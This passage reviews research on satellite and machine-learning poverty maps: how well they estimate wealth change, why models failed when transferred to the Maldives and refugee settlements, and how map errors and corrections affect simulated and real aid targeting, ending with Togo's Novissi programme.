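When most of the older census was removed, R² fell by about 30% for wealth levels in both countries, but by more than half for change in Malawi and over a third for change in Mozambique. Change is the difference between two levels, so any error in the earlier level carries over into the estimate of change. With the training data cut to 5% of each census, Tempov still gave reasonable estimates of both levels and change, while the R² of several competing models fell to nearly zero.

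### What improved on earlier attempts

In earlier studies, models measured change poorly. Yeh and colleagues' models explained 15% to 17% of the variation in change, both when they matched each surveyed village to the nearest one in an earlier survey round and when they used household surveys that returned to the same places. Models that used night lights alone explained less than 1%, because the lights in these villages hardly changed. When the researchers instead built an index from the changes in what each household owned, the model explained 35%, and up to 50% after averaging over districts. *The Local Economic Impact of Mineral Mining in Africa* (2021) found a correlation of 0.35 between predicted and surveyed changes, which is about 12% of the variation. In *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources*, which covered far more countries, averaging over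 districts hardly helped.

| Study | How it measured change on the ground | Variation in change explained |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Nearby villages in successive surveys, and repeat household visits | 15–17% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Index of changes in assets, from repeat household visits | 35% for villages, up to 50% for districts |
| *The Local Economic Impact of Mineral Mining in Africa* | Repeat household visits | About 12% |
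| *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources* | Surveys in up to 59 countries | 4% for villages, 6% for districts |
| Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos | Repeat household visits in five countries | Under 4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two full censuses ten years apart | 69% in Malawi, 46% in Mozambique |

Part of the improvement comes from better data, because censuses are less noisy than surveys and ten years gives wealth more time to change. In Malawi, the squared differences between the two censuses equal 58% of the variation in 2018 (1 minus the R² of 0.42), so wealth changed a lot, though some of this may be a general rise, which does not count toward a score for change. The model also matters, since several rival models scored close to zero on the same censuses. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain with ordinary survey data.

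Much of the same team took an intermediate step in *Dynamic, High-Resolution Wealth Measurement in Data-Scarce Environments* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank working paper later published in the *Journal of Development Economics*. They used household census records from four African countries and found that transformers, the type of network Tempov also uses, gave the most accurate estimates of both wealth and its change over time. On the Malawi and Mozambique censuses, Tempov outperformed a transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs.

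### What a map of change can be used for

Zheng and colleagues used Tempov to map changes in wealth across Africa between 2015 and 2025. The map shows gains mainly in parts of West and East Africa and declines in parts of Southern and Central Africa. It broadly agrees with trends in GDP per person in the eight countries they compared, which is decent support for using the map to see which large regions are pulling ahead or falling behind.

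GDP can't confirm the finer detail, because differences between countries explain only about a third of the variation in the predicted changes. Recent surveys can't always confirm it either. The training data stop in 2013 for Namibia and 2016 for South Africa, so the declines predicted there are based on images rather than recent surveys. Zheng and colleagues also found that local temperature trends were among the stronger predictors of the changes, though they warn against reading this as cause and effect. Tempov uses infrared bands that respond to vegetation and moisture, so land that has dried out might look poorer even if the people there are no poorer.

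Change is hard to measure in a single village. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) built a model with an R² of 0.75 and widened the range around each estimate until the ranges contained the surveyed value 90% of the time in places the model had not trained on. On a wealth scale from 0 to 100, the typical range was 28.7 points wide. A range of that width around the average runs from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with a television and a refrigerator. If the errors in two years were independent, the range for the change between them would be about √2 times as wide, or 41 points. Few villages change by nearly that much, though errors that stay the same from year to year would cancel and make the range narrower.

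Averaging helps. *Deep learning with satellite images enables high-resolution income estimation*, which mapped incomes in Buenos Aires for 2013, 2018 and 2022, therefore advises users to average its estimates over a neighbourhood or census tract rather than rely on single cells.

Judging the effect of a single development project is harder still, because the project may change the image directly. If a government paves a road, a model that associates paved roads with wealth could raise its estimate for nearby villages even if nobody's income changed. Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos concluded that public satellite data cannot show which policies raise living standards.

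*Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact* (2021) is one counter-example. It recovered the effect of a large anti-poverty programme in Kenya from satellite images. The programme was a randomised trial, so the model's errors would tend to cancel when the researchers compared many households that received help with similar ones that did not. The images were also sharp enough to measure the size of individual buildings, which is a more direct sign of housing than a general wealth score. A map of change like Tempov's has neither advantage when used to judge a single project.

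### Two countries with good censuses

The strongest evidence on change comes from Malawi and Mozambique, which each completed two censuses ten years apart. Although the countries are neighbours, the score for change was 0.69 in one and 0.46 in the other, and two results are too few to explain the difference or predict the score in a third country. Zheng and colleagues also tested Tempov in Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh, but only on wealth levels, because the DHS rarely surveys the same village twice.

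Places where war or displacement has prevented a census may also change in ways that Malawi and Mozambique did not. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (2026) estimates living conditions in settlements of displaced people. The researchers could not test its predictions of change because no survey had been repeated in the same locations. They describe their South Sudan estimates as projections consistent with what is known about the crisis there, not as measurements of how people's lives have changed.

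## Transfers that failed: Indonesia to the Maldives, and settlements of displaced people

Wealth models have transferred well mostly between poor African countries where the same survey programme measures the same asset index. They do much worse when the new place has a different range of wealth, a different measure of poverty or an unusual kind of settlement. Head, Manguin and colleagues reported early evidence of this in *Can Human Development be Measured with Satellite Imagery?* (2017), which tested the method of Jean and colleagues on new countries and new outcomes.

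### The method beyond Africa and beyond wealth

Head and colleagues trained a new network on night-time brightness in each of four countries, Rwanda, Nigeria, Haiti and Nepal, then fitted a regression from its visual features to the country's own DHS answers. Every model therefore had local data, and they transferred only the method between countries. The R² for wealth was 0.74 in both Rwanda and Nigeria, 0.64 in Nepal and 0.51 in Haiti.

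The model predicted most other outcomes less accurately. In Rwanda, R² was 0.47 for education, 0.26 for the time it takes to reach drinking water and 0.06 for children's weight relative to their height. Accuracy for the same outcome also varied between countries. The model explained 63% of the variation in mosquito nets per household in Nepal, but 5% in Haiti. It explained 69% of the variation in access to electricity in Rwanda and 24% in Nepal, where far more homes have electricity and people live farther apart.

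This may be partly because the network learned which features matter by predicting the brightness of night lights, so it may overlook features related to health or water but not to light. The surveys may also contribute, since a wealth index averages out mistakes across many questions, while most of the other outcomes depend on a single question.

The method was also sensitive to its settings. With mostly default settings, it scored 0.71 for wealth in Rwanda but only 0.53 in Nigeria and 0.35 in Nepal, so testing it only in Rwanda would not have revealed the problem. In tests in Haiti, most of this sensitivity came from one setting in the final regression. The researchers chose that setting by checking predictions against local survey data, which is not possible in a country without a survey.

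### Indonesia to the Maldives

The Asian Development Bank (ADB) and the data firm World Data Lab applied a model trained in one country to another. Development Asia's *How AI and Satellites are Transforming Poverty Analysis*, an article by members of the team, describes the test. The team trained the model on village and district poverty rates from Indonesia. Its inputs were features from daytime and night-time images, population density, air pollution, land temperature and the locations of schools, hospitals and businesses. The model was a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, and it estimated a poverty rate for each 2.4 km square.

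The model explained up to 52% of the variation in poverty rates in Indonesia. Even within Indonesia, the useful inputs differed by province. Night lights and built-up area worked well in urban, industrial Banten, while vegetation and slope worked well in the farming areas of East Java. The team then applied the model to the Maldives, chosen partly because its landscape looks much more uniform from above than Indonesia's, but it predicted poverty there poorly. The highest poverty rate observed in the Maldives was below the median rate in Indonesia.

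Development Asia gives no error figure for the Maldives, but the difference between the two countries' ranges of poverty rates is enough to explain large errors. A random forest estimates a place's poverty rate by averaging the rates of training places with similar inputs. About half of the Indonesian places were poorer than anywhere in the Maldives, and many of them contribute to those averages. The model can produce a low rate only when the inputs clearly separate Indonesia's least poor places from poorer ones, and inputs that explain half of the variation often don't.

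An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose Indonesian poverty rates follow a bell curve with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 6 points, and the model is tested only on Indonesian villages that resemble the Maldives, with an average rate of 4% and a standard deviation of 2 points. If the model explains 52% of the variation across Indonesia, its estimate for a village will fall, on average, 52% of the way from the overall average to the village's true rate. Its estimates for these villages would therefore average about 6.9%. A true gap of 2 points between two villages would shrink to about 1 point, and random scatter of about 3 points would mostly hide it. The R² would be about −3.6 and the r² about 0.11, even though the villages are all in Indonesia and the relationship between images and poverty has not changed.

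The low r² is a harder problem than the error in the average. Subtracting 2.9 points from every estimate would correct the average, but the estimates would still barely separate poorer villages from better-off ones. Development Asia recommends local calibration and adding Maldivian data on household consumption and employment. If the calculation is roughly right, the extra data would help more than calibration.

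The Maldives also defines poverty differently from Indonesia, which a model cannot detect from satellite images. Indonesia's poverty line, as the World Bank describes it, is the cost of 2,100 calories a day plus a small amount for other basics. Statistics Maldives (2018) sets the national line at half of the median person's spending, or 74 rufiyaa a day. If everyone's spending doubled, Indonesia's poverty rate would fall sharply and the Maldives' would stay the same, though houses and roads might look better in both countries. The difference in range would probably be even wider if both countries used a line as basic as Indonesia's, because the World Bank finds negligible poverty in the Maldives even at $3.65 a day.

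Geography adds to the problem because a 2.4 km square covers 576 hectares, more than almost any Maldivian island, so most of a typical square is sea. The World Bank's *Poverty and inequality in Maldives 2022* (2022) reports that tourism and industry occupy separate enclaves, while the general population lives on administrative islands. A bright area in the Maldives may therefore be a resort, whereas in Indonesia the residents of a bright area usually benefit from whatever makes it bright. The ADB team does not report whether this difference caused errors in the model's predictions.

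It is also unclear how much a satellite map could add in the Maldives. The largest gap is already known, with income poverty below 3% in the capital, Malé, and close to 13% in the outlying atolls, according to *One third of Maldivians multidimensionally poor, new study finds*, a news report on a national study. To add to this, a map would have to rank the atoll islands against each other, but surveys interview few people there. The Asian Development Bank's *Mapping the Spatial Distribution of Poverty in Maldives* (2025) lists small samples among the difficulties and recommends local models. It also covers small area estimation, which combines a household survey with the census and does not need a model from another country.

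### Camps and settlements of displaced people

The Maldives were less poor than most of the places in the training data, whereas refugees and other displaced people are usually poorer than the people in the data used to train models for them. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings*, by researchers at the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), Chalmers University and the World Bank, tested a model in South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia. The model builds on the ten-image model of Pettersson and colleagues and was trained on 1.2 million households from 140 DHS surveys in 36 African countries between 1990 and 2020.

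National surveys rarely include refugees, so the local data came from surveys UNHCR ran between 2023 and 2025. Nearly 18,000 responses came from refugees, internally displaced people, returnees and host communities. The researchers combined answers on possessions, housing, services, food and land into an index from 0 to 100. One of the two South Sudan surveys had no questions on possessions, so its index relied on housing, services and food. The researchers then averaged the index within squares 6.72 km wide and dropped squares with fewer than five households, which left 608 squares in the three countries.

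A camp can look prosperous in satellite images even when its residents are poor. Dense buildings, roads and water points often go with higher incomes in ordinary villages and towns, but in a camp an aid agency may have provided them for people who lost their possessions when they fled, depend on assistance and have little access to land or jobs. Most camps are also much smaller than the 6.72 km square that each image covers, so the image usually includes the surrounding host community. Settlement maps tend to miss refugee settlements altogether, because few of them appear in the data used to train and check those maps.

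Without any local training, the model's estimates clustered near the average of its DHS training data. The scores were poor in all three countries:

| Country | R² without local data | r² without local data | R² after local training (appendix) | R² after local training (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Cameroon | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Zambia | −0.49 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

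The r² column, calculated from the paper's correlations, shows that the ranking was wrong as well as the level. Shifting and stretching the estimates could have raised R² to at most r², which is 0.17 in Cameroon and 0.04 in Zambia. This is a worse failure than Tempov's in African countries without survey data, where mainly the level was wrong.

To adapt the model, the researchers kept its early layers, which pick out general visual patterns, and retrained the later ones on the UNHCR data. They also added data on the presence, height and density of buildings. To get more training examples, they shifted the frame around crowded settlements to create overlapping images, which raised the number of squares to 1,123 but added no new households. They divided each country into four regions, trained on two, used the third to choose between versions of the model and tested on the fourth. Because the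 model had already seen other regions of each test country, the results do not show how it would do in a fourth country.

The paper gives two sets of scores after local training, one in the main text and one in the appendix. Both are labelled as test results for the same three countries, and the paper does not explain the difference. The appendix figures are probably more reliable, because the average error for all three countries together (5.49 index points) is larger than each country's error in the main text (3.55, 5.48 and 4.53), which is impossible if the figures describe the same squares. The appendix errors (5.99, 5.21 and 5.42) are consistent with that average. The comparison before and after training is also uneven in South Sudan, where the scores imply that the true values varied much more in the first test than in the second.

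An error of five or six points is large for this population. Three Zambian camps had average indices of 17.3, 17.6 and 15.9, so the model could not reliably identify the poorest camp. It also rated the poorest squares too high and the better-off ones too low. The researchers used the model to project that the average index in their South Sudan study area fell by 5.9 points between 2023 and 2025. Averaging over many squares cancels random errors in that estimate, but not an error that all the squares share.

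The model did better on squares that overlapped a camp, with an R² of 0.66 compared with 0.41 elsewhere. The researchers suggest this is because camps have more consistent visible features, such as dwelling density and layout, though they note that differences in the samples may explain part of the gap. The images also overlap, so several test squares can show the same camp, which is another reason for caution.

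### What a planner could have known beforehand

In both cases, the new population fell in a narrow band near one end of the training range, and the local measure of poverty differed from the one used to train the model. A planner could have discovered both facts without a new survey, because national poverty rates and their definitions are public, and UNHCR already knew that national surveys leave out most refugees.

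This would have been reason to expect failure, but not enough to estimate its size. The same model scored 0.05 in Cameroon and −0.49 in Zambia, and nothing known in advance would obviously have predicted which would be worse. The estimates also clustered near the training average, which was a further clue. But a region where everyone is about equally poor would produce the same pattern, and the three Zambian camps really are alike. Software that flags unfamiliar-looking images would not detect a different poverty line.

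Better algorithms may not help much where models are weakest. In *Spatial Heterogeneity in Machine Learning-Based Poverty Mapping*, Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2025) found that spatial models improved accuracy overall but only marginally where predictions were already poor, and called for more representative training data. Collecting such data need not take years. The displacement study cites an earlier phone survey that took four weeks and cost about $12,000, and was used to calibrate a wealth model built on mobile phone records. But a phone survey in a camp would miss households without a phone, which may well be the poorest.

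## How errors in poverty maps change who receives aid: a ten-country audit

In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) built wealth maps for ten countries: Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. They then simulated aid programmes that used the maps to decide where money goes, and identified which places gained and lost.

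The audit's models had plenty of local data, unlike those used in the Maldives and South Sudan. The researchers trained a separate model in each country on a random three quarters of its surveyed places, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with new random splits. The inputs came from MOSAIKS, a public collection of image features extracted by a network with random, untrained filters. The measure of true wealth was an asset index in eight countries, household income in the United States and estimated consumption in India. Random splits make a model look more accurate than it would be in a new place, so a map of an unfamiliar country would probably have larger errors.

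### Accuracy within towns and within the countryside

Across whole countries, the maps explained between 47% and 70% of the variation in wealth. The rank correlation, which is 1 when a map puts every place in the right order by wealth, was between 0.71 and 0.83. It was only 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones. In every country, the correlation for at least one of the two groups was well below the national figure, much as Yeh and colleagues had found in Africa. The maps ranked rural places better than urban ones in seven countries, and urban places better in Colombia, Peru and the United States.

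To see how well a map could do just by recognising towns, the researchers trained a second model to estimate whether a place was urban, then used its output as a wealth map. In Honduras, this substitute had a rank correlation of 0.75 with true wealth, compared with 0.82 for the real wealth map. In Indonesia, the figures were 0.71 and 0.78. The substitute did much worse in Mexico (0.57 against 0.83) and was almost useless in India and the United States, where urban places are only slightly richer than rural ones in these data.

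Algama and colleagues found a similar gap in Sri Lanka, with a rank correlation of 0.756 among rural divisions and 0.516 among urban ones. The asset index they used as reference data may have contributed to the gap. All 1,925 divisions below their threshold for severe deprivation were rural, so the index may not capture poverty in cities. Errors were also 10.8% larger in the third of divisions that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least, so maps may be less accurate for poor settlements surrounded by richer ones.

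### Who gained and who lost

Aiken and colleagues simulated a programme that gives aid to the poorest 20% of places in each country. When the programme used the maps, it selected 54% to 71% of the places that should have received aid. A programme for the poorest 20% of rural places selected 38% to 73%, and one for the poorest 20% of urban places selected 46% to 65%. The table shows how the national programme divided its aid between urban and rural places.

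| Country | Rank correlation between wealth and being urban | Rural share of aid, using true wealth | Rural share of aid, using the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.72 | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| Honduras | 0.75 | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| India | 0.30 | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Indonesia | 0.72 | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Kenya | 0.60 | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Mexico | 0.51 | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Nigeria | 0.58 | 93.1% | 90.7% |
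| Peru | 0.77 | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Philippines | 0.53 | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| United States | 0.28 | 50.0% | 52.1% |

In eight countries the map moved aid from the countryside to towns, and in the Philippines and the United States it did the reverse. A shift of a few percentage points can be a large loss for the group that receives less. In the Philippines, urban places should have received 9.7% of the aid but got 6.4%, losing about a third of their share.

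Most of the errors were unrelated to the urban–rural divide. In Honduras, almost every place in the poorest fifth is rural, and less than 4% of the places the map chose were urban. Yet the map missed at least 29% of the places that should have received aid, so in most cases one rural place received aid meant for another. A government that checked only whether rural areas received a fair share of aid would not notice these errors.

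### How shrinkage moves money

Aiken and colleagues attribute the shifts partly to shrinkage, the pull of predictions towards the average. In all ten countries, the maps made rural places look richer than they were and urban places look poorer.

Shrinkage can make a programme with a fixed poverty line select too few places when the line is low and too many when it is high. Suppose five places have true wealth of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the model predicts half of each value, or −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A programme that pays $100,000 to every place below −0.9 should select the first two and spend $200,000. It selects only the first, because the second has a predicted wealth of −0.5, and half of the money stays unspent. With a line of 0.9, the programme should select three places but selects four, including one with a true wealth of 1.

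A programme that picks the poorest two of the five places still picks the right ones, unless the model shrinks some predictions toward the average more than others. For example, if the model predicts −1 for a village whose true wealth score is −2, and −1.1 for a town whose true score is −1.2, the programme will rank the town as poorer than the village.

Random error also moves aid towards towns in a country like Honduras. Since almost all of the poorest places there are rural, a mistake can easily replace a rural place with an urban one but can hardly do the opposite. Aiken and colleagues tested this by adding random noise, as large as the map's errors, to the true wealth values. In most countries the noisy values made the countryside look too well off compared with towns, usually by more than the satellite map did.

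Noise cannot explain the results in the Philippines or the United States, where it pushed the ranking in the opposite direction from the map. Aiken and colleagues suggest that these maps relied too heavily on the link between towns and wealth, so poor urban neighbourhoods looked rich.

The evidence for this second explanation is suggestive but limited. The researchers say that rural areas lost aid where wealth and urbanisation are strongly linked, and gained where the link is weak. But by their own figures, the correlation was 0.30 in India and 0.51 in Mexico, where rural areas lost aid, and 0.53 in the Philippines, where they gained. The researchers also checked whether rural areas gained more in the simulation runs where predicted wealth followed predicted urbanisation most closely. That correlation was 0.47 in the United States, 0.19 in the Philippines, and below 0.12 everywhere else.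 A government could not reliably predict from one published statistic which way its own map would err.

### Correcting the errors

Aiken and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds one fixed amount to every urban prediction and another to every rural prediction, so that each group's average matches its true average in the training data. This often brought the division of aid between urban and rural areas closer to the correct one. But it always moves aid towards rural areas, so it can make the division less accurate in the Philippines and the United States, and in Mexico it gave rural areas too much. The second sets a separate cut-off for each group, so that urban and rural areas each receive their correct share of aid, as calculated from the training data. This nearly reproduced the correct division in all ten countries.

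Both remedies need official classifications of which places are urban, and neither helped much when the researchers used satellite estimates instead. They don't change the order of places within a group, so they can't correct the mistakes that send one village's aid to another. Estimating the adjustments also requires local wealth data, which a country without a survey lacks.

Other kinds of data might improve the ranking itself. In Sri Lanka, a model with only satellite indicators found 69% of the 25 poorest districts, and adding phone records and features from a neural network raised this to 86%. Algama and colleagues did not test the two additions separately, so it is unclear which helped.

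Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, proposed two corrections for shrinkage. The simpler one assumes that predicted and true wealth have a straight-line relation:

predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m + random error

Here k is the shrinkage factor and m is a constant. The researchers estimate both from surveyed places that the model did not train on, then subtract m from each new prediction and divide by k. In the five-place example, k is 0.5 and m is 0, so doubling each prediction restores the true values and the programme selects both places.

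Their own model, trained on about 69,000 surveyed places in Africa, had an average k of 0.79 and an R² between 0.74 and 0.76. These numbers are similar because the slope k equals the R² when a model's predictions are right on average for each predicted value. Even an accurate model therefore shrinks its predictions when images do not fully determine wealth, and a less accurate model shrinks them more.

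Dividing by k also enlarges the random errors, so the correction works better for averages than for single places. Suppose true wealth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a model has an R² and a k of 0.75. About 18% of places are truly below −0.9, but the uncorrected predictions put 15% there and the corrected ones put 22% there. When many places are averaged, the random errors mostly cancel and the correction works as intended. The paper uses it to compare regional averages and to estimate the effects of aid projects.

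The second correction, Tweedie's correction, adjusts each prediction by an amount that depends on how the predictions are distributed around it. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, are equally large everywhere and are unrelated to true wealth. For regional averages, it raised the slope between true and predicted wealth from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points on a 100-point scale. In regions with at least 100 surveyed places, the slope reached 0.99. The paper's code is worth checking before using the correction, because the printed formula, with the settings described, would pull predictions further towards the average.

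The researchers tested both corrections on randomly chosen places in countries the model already knew. In a new country, k and m may be different. If the model in the five-place example shrank wealth to a quarter of its true value there, doubling the predictions would give −1 for the poorest place and −0.5 for the second poorest, and the programme would again miss the second poorest. The researchers warn that their corrections address shrinkage but not every bias.

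### Nigeria: a map against an ordinary survey

No government has perfect data, so a poverty map should be compared with the data the government would otherwise use to allocate aid. In early 2020, Nigeria's best data could describe poverty only at the state level. In *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, Smythe and Blumenstock simulated programmes that gave equal payments to everyone in the poorest areas, chosen using either the wealth map of Chi and colleagues or the 2018 DHS. They judged the results against a survey of 22,110 households that neither method had used.

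The DHS had interviewed no one in most of Nigeria's wards, the smallest administrative areas. For those wards, the survey method used the average of the local government area, the next level up, or of the state. The table shows what share of payments went to poor people when the programme had enough money for a tenth of Nigeria's poor. "Poor" means the 40.5% of households with the fewest assets.

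| Areas chosen | Using the survey | Using the map | Using the evaluation survey itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 80% | 68% | 81% |
| Local government areas | 82% | 86% | 98% |
| Wards | 79% | 92% | 100% |

The survey was better for choosing states, because it was designed to represent each one, but the map was better for choosing wards. In a programme for 7.3 million people, using the map would have meant paying about 600,000 people who were not poor, compared with 1.56 million using the survey. Both methods did worse when the programme targeted the poorest 8.2% of households. Only 41% of payments based on the map would have gone to them, compared with 31% of those based on the survey.

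The map's advantage is likely to be smaller in practice. The simulation used only the 464 wards that both surveys had visited, so the map's training data included interviews from the same wards used to test it. This probably made a modest difference, since the map's correlation with true wealth was 0.79 in wards with DHS interviews and 0.76 in wards without, though it did worse in very remote places. Smythe and Blumenstock also could have used a stronger survey method. Chi and colleagues had found that giving each unsurveyed ward the wealth of the nearest surveyed one worked better than their own map.

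The third reason is that Nigeria used the map for a different purpose. Its COVID-19 programme, which began payments in January 2021 and eventually paid one million people, was for the urban poor. Nigeria is one of the seven countries where Aiken and colleagues found satellite maps less accurate within towns than within the countryside. Smythe and Blumenstock evaluated urban targeting separately in a supplement, and those results are a better guide to the programme than the national figures.

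The audit also covered how aid would be divided between social groups. Households headed by women received less than their share under every method, even when aid was allocated using the evaluation survey's own data. Igbo speakers received too little and Hausa speakers too much. Aid was divided about as unevenly with the map as with the survey, so these gaps seem to come mainly from choosing areas instead of households. All of these programmes were simulated, unlike Togo's emergency cash transfers, which paid people on the basis of satellite and phone data.

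### Attaching a range to each estimate

A programme could also treat uncertain places differently from clear ones. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues trained a model to predict a range for each place, then used the range to decide whether the place should get aid, get nothing or be surveyed first.

The model estimates percentiles. For the 95th percentile, training penalises an estimate that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is equally far too high. This pushes the estimate towards a value that true wealth exceeds only about 5% of the time. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the true value for 90% of places, but it did so for 79.5%.

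A method called conformal prediction corrects the shortfall. The researchers set aside surveyed places that the model had not trained on and measured how far each true value fell outside its range, using negative distances for values inside. With 100 such places and a target of 90%, they would widen every range at both ends by the 91st smallest distance. In the test, the adjusted ranges contained the true value for 90.0% of places. The test places were at least 9.5 km from any training place but mostly in the same countries, so the result does not show that the ranges would contain 90% of true values in a new country.

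The ranges are wide. A typical one spans 28.7 points out of 100 and would contain about 40% of all surveyed places if it were centred on the average. But only one end of the range matters at a time when deciding whether a place is below a poverty line, so the researchers set two margins. They used poor calibration places to decide how high an estimate must be before the programme can safely rule a place out, and better-off ones to decide how low it must be before the programme can pay without checking. Places with estimates in between stay undecided. The table shows the results for a poverty line of 20 and a target of no more than 5% errors on each side.

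| Decision rule | Poor places wrongly ruled out | Better-off places wrongly counted as poor | Places decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Ordinary calibrated range | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Separate margins on each side | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

An ordinary map would have wrongly excluded one in five poor places. With separate margins, the map wrongly excludes one in twenty, and the programme must send interviewers to the 31% of places still undecided.

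The researchers then simulated a full aid programme using this method in 17 countries, each time with a model trained only on other countries. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods in each country qualified for aid, and the cost of interviews came out of the money for recipients. On average, the method gave each eligible neighbourhood more than paying everyone or surveying everyone did, whatever share of eligible neighbourhoods the programme was allowed to miss, from zero to 30%.

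The size of this advantage depends heavily on the budget, and the method is most useful when budgets are small compared with the cost of finding the poor. The researchers assumed that surveying one neighbourhood cost 100 and that the whole budget was 100 per neighbourhood, so surveying everyone would use up all the money. With a budget ten times as large, surveying everyone would leave 900 per neighbourhood, or 3,600 for each eligible one, out of a possible 4,000. No method that had to reach every eligible neighbourhood could beat that by more than 11%.

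The 5% limit on missed places is also an average over the whole population, so it could be met even if most of the missed places were poor urban neighbourhoods. In the simulated maps, direct aid went mostly to poorer rural areas, dense urban centres mostly received nothing, and many smaller cities were assigned surveys. Separate calibration for urban and rural places could help. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) examined African wealth data for 2014 to 2016 and found that ranges calibrated on only one of the two groups were too narrow and contained the true value too rarely. Merging the two sets of ranges made them too wide.

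The main risk in an unfamiliar country is that the places used for calibration do not resemble the places that receive the aid. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) addresses part of this problem by giving more weight to calibration places whose images resemble those of the new region. In the paper's experiments, methods that ignored this difference exceeded their error targets too often, and adding more calibration data made this worse because it increased confidence in the wrong answer. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each region where a programme operates.

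### Flagging unfamiliar places

Before any survey exists, a planner can at least measure how much a place differs from the training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a method for environmental maps that works with any model that uses a list of inputs, such as night lights, road density and vegetation:

1. Put every input on a common scale, by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
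2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model, so that a difference in an input the model barely uses counts for little.
3. Measure the distance from the new place to the most similar training place.
4. Divide by the average distance between training places. The result is the dissimilarity index.

In the worked example, the nearest training place is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. A new place identical to a training place would score 0.

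To set a cut-off for the index, they calculate it for each training place, measuring distance only to places from other parts of the cross-validation. The cut-off is the value that 95% of training places fall below. New places under the cut-off form the "area of applicability", where the model's tested error should hold on average. The test must match the intended use here too. If a wealth map were tested by leaving out whole countries, the area would be larger than with a random test, but so would the error that applies inside it.

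The researchers chose the 95% cut-off after 972 simulations with an invented variable that they could calculate everywhere in Europe. In one simulation, a model trained on 50 places had a typical error of 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation between the index and the size of the error was 0.71. The disagreement between the model's decision trees, which is the usual measure of uncertainty for this type of model, did not match the pattern of errors.

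The cut-off is partly a convention. *waywiser* (2023), a software package that offers the method, describes a later rule based on the spread of the middle half of the training values. The original index treats a place near one isolated training point the same as a place surrounded by many. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore adds a count of nearby training points.

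The index would probably predict errors less well for wealth than it did in these simulations. The invented variable depended entirely on climate inputs, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. Wealth also depends on things that no image shows, and Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link in such cases. A model can be right about an unfamiliar place by luck, so a high index does not prove that the estimate is wrong.

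A low index can be more misleading. The method compares only inputs, so it cannot detect when similar images correspond to different levels of wealth in the new place. Suppose every training village with dense buildings, a road and a water point has a wealth of about 1. A refugee camp has the same features because an aid agency built them, but its true wealth is −1. The camp's dissimilarity index would be close to 0, and the model would estimate its wealth at 1 without any warning to the planner.

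Lou and Luo show that this kind of change cannot be estimated from images without local measurements, so a lack of warnings is not evidence that a map is safe to use. Meyer and Pebesma suggest using the index to choose where to collect new data. But if interviewers visited only the flagged places, they would never reach the camp, so some interviews should take place where the images look familiar.

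## Togo's emergency cash transfers, targeted by satellite and phone data

Togo used a satellite wealth map to help decide who received cash aid, whereas most of the aid programmes described so far were only simulated. In late 2020 its government used the map of Chi and colleagues to pick the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. It then used a second model, trained on mobile phone records, to choose whom to pay in those cantons.

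### Starting from the voter roll

Togo has about 8 million people, and more than half live below the international poverty line. When COVID-19 reached the country in March 2020, the government imposed a lockdown that stopped many people from working. On 8 April it launched Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewe) to send them cash. *Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023), a case study by the government and the World Bank, reports that officials designed the programme in ten days. People registered by dialling in from any mobile phone and received the money in their mobile money accounts. Women received about $22.50 a month and men $20, for three months.

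Governments often choose recipients from a social registry, a database of households' members, housing and possessions, but Togo did not have one. Its last census, in 2011, recorded nothing about wealth, and its latest survey of living standards had reached only 6,171 households. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers* describes collecting data for a new registry during the pandemic as impractical.

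Togo's voter roll was only a few months old and listed a home area and an occupation for each of its 3.6 million entries, so the government used it to pay informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. About 510,000 people received money in this phase.

Paying informal workers first made sense in a lockdown, but it did not work well for finding the poorest people. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, simulated a national programme that used this rule. It reached 24% of the poorest people, fewer than the 29% that random selection would have reached.

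### Cantons by satellite, people by phone

In November 2020 the government extended Novissi to rural areas with money from GiveDirectly. The government wanted to reach the poorest areas first, then the poorest phone subscribers within them.

The government used the satellite map only to choose areas. Researchers averaged the map's wealth estimates within each of the 397 cantons, weighted by population, and the government selected the 100 poorest. People whose voter cards were registered elsewhere could not receive money, however poor they were.

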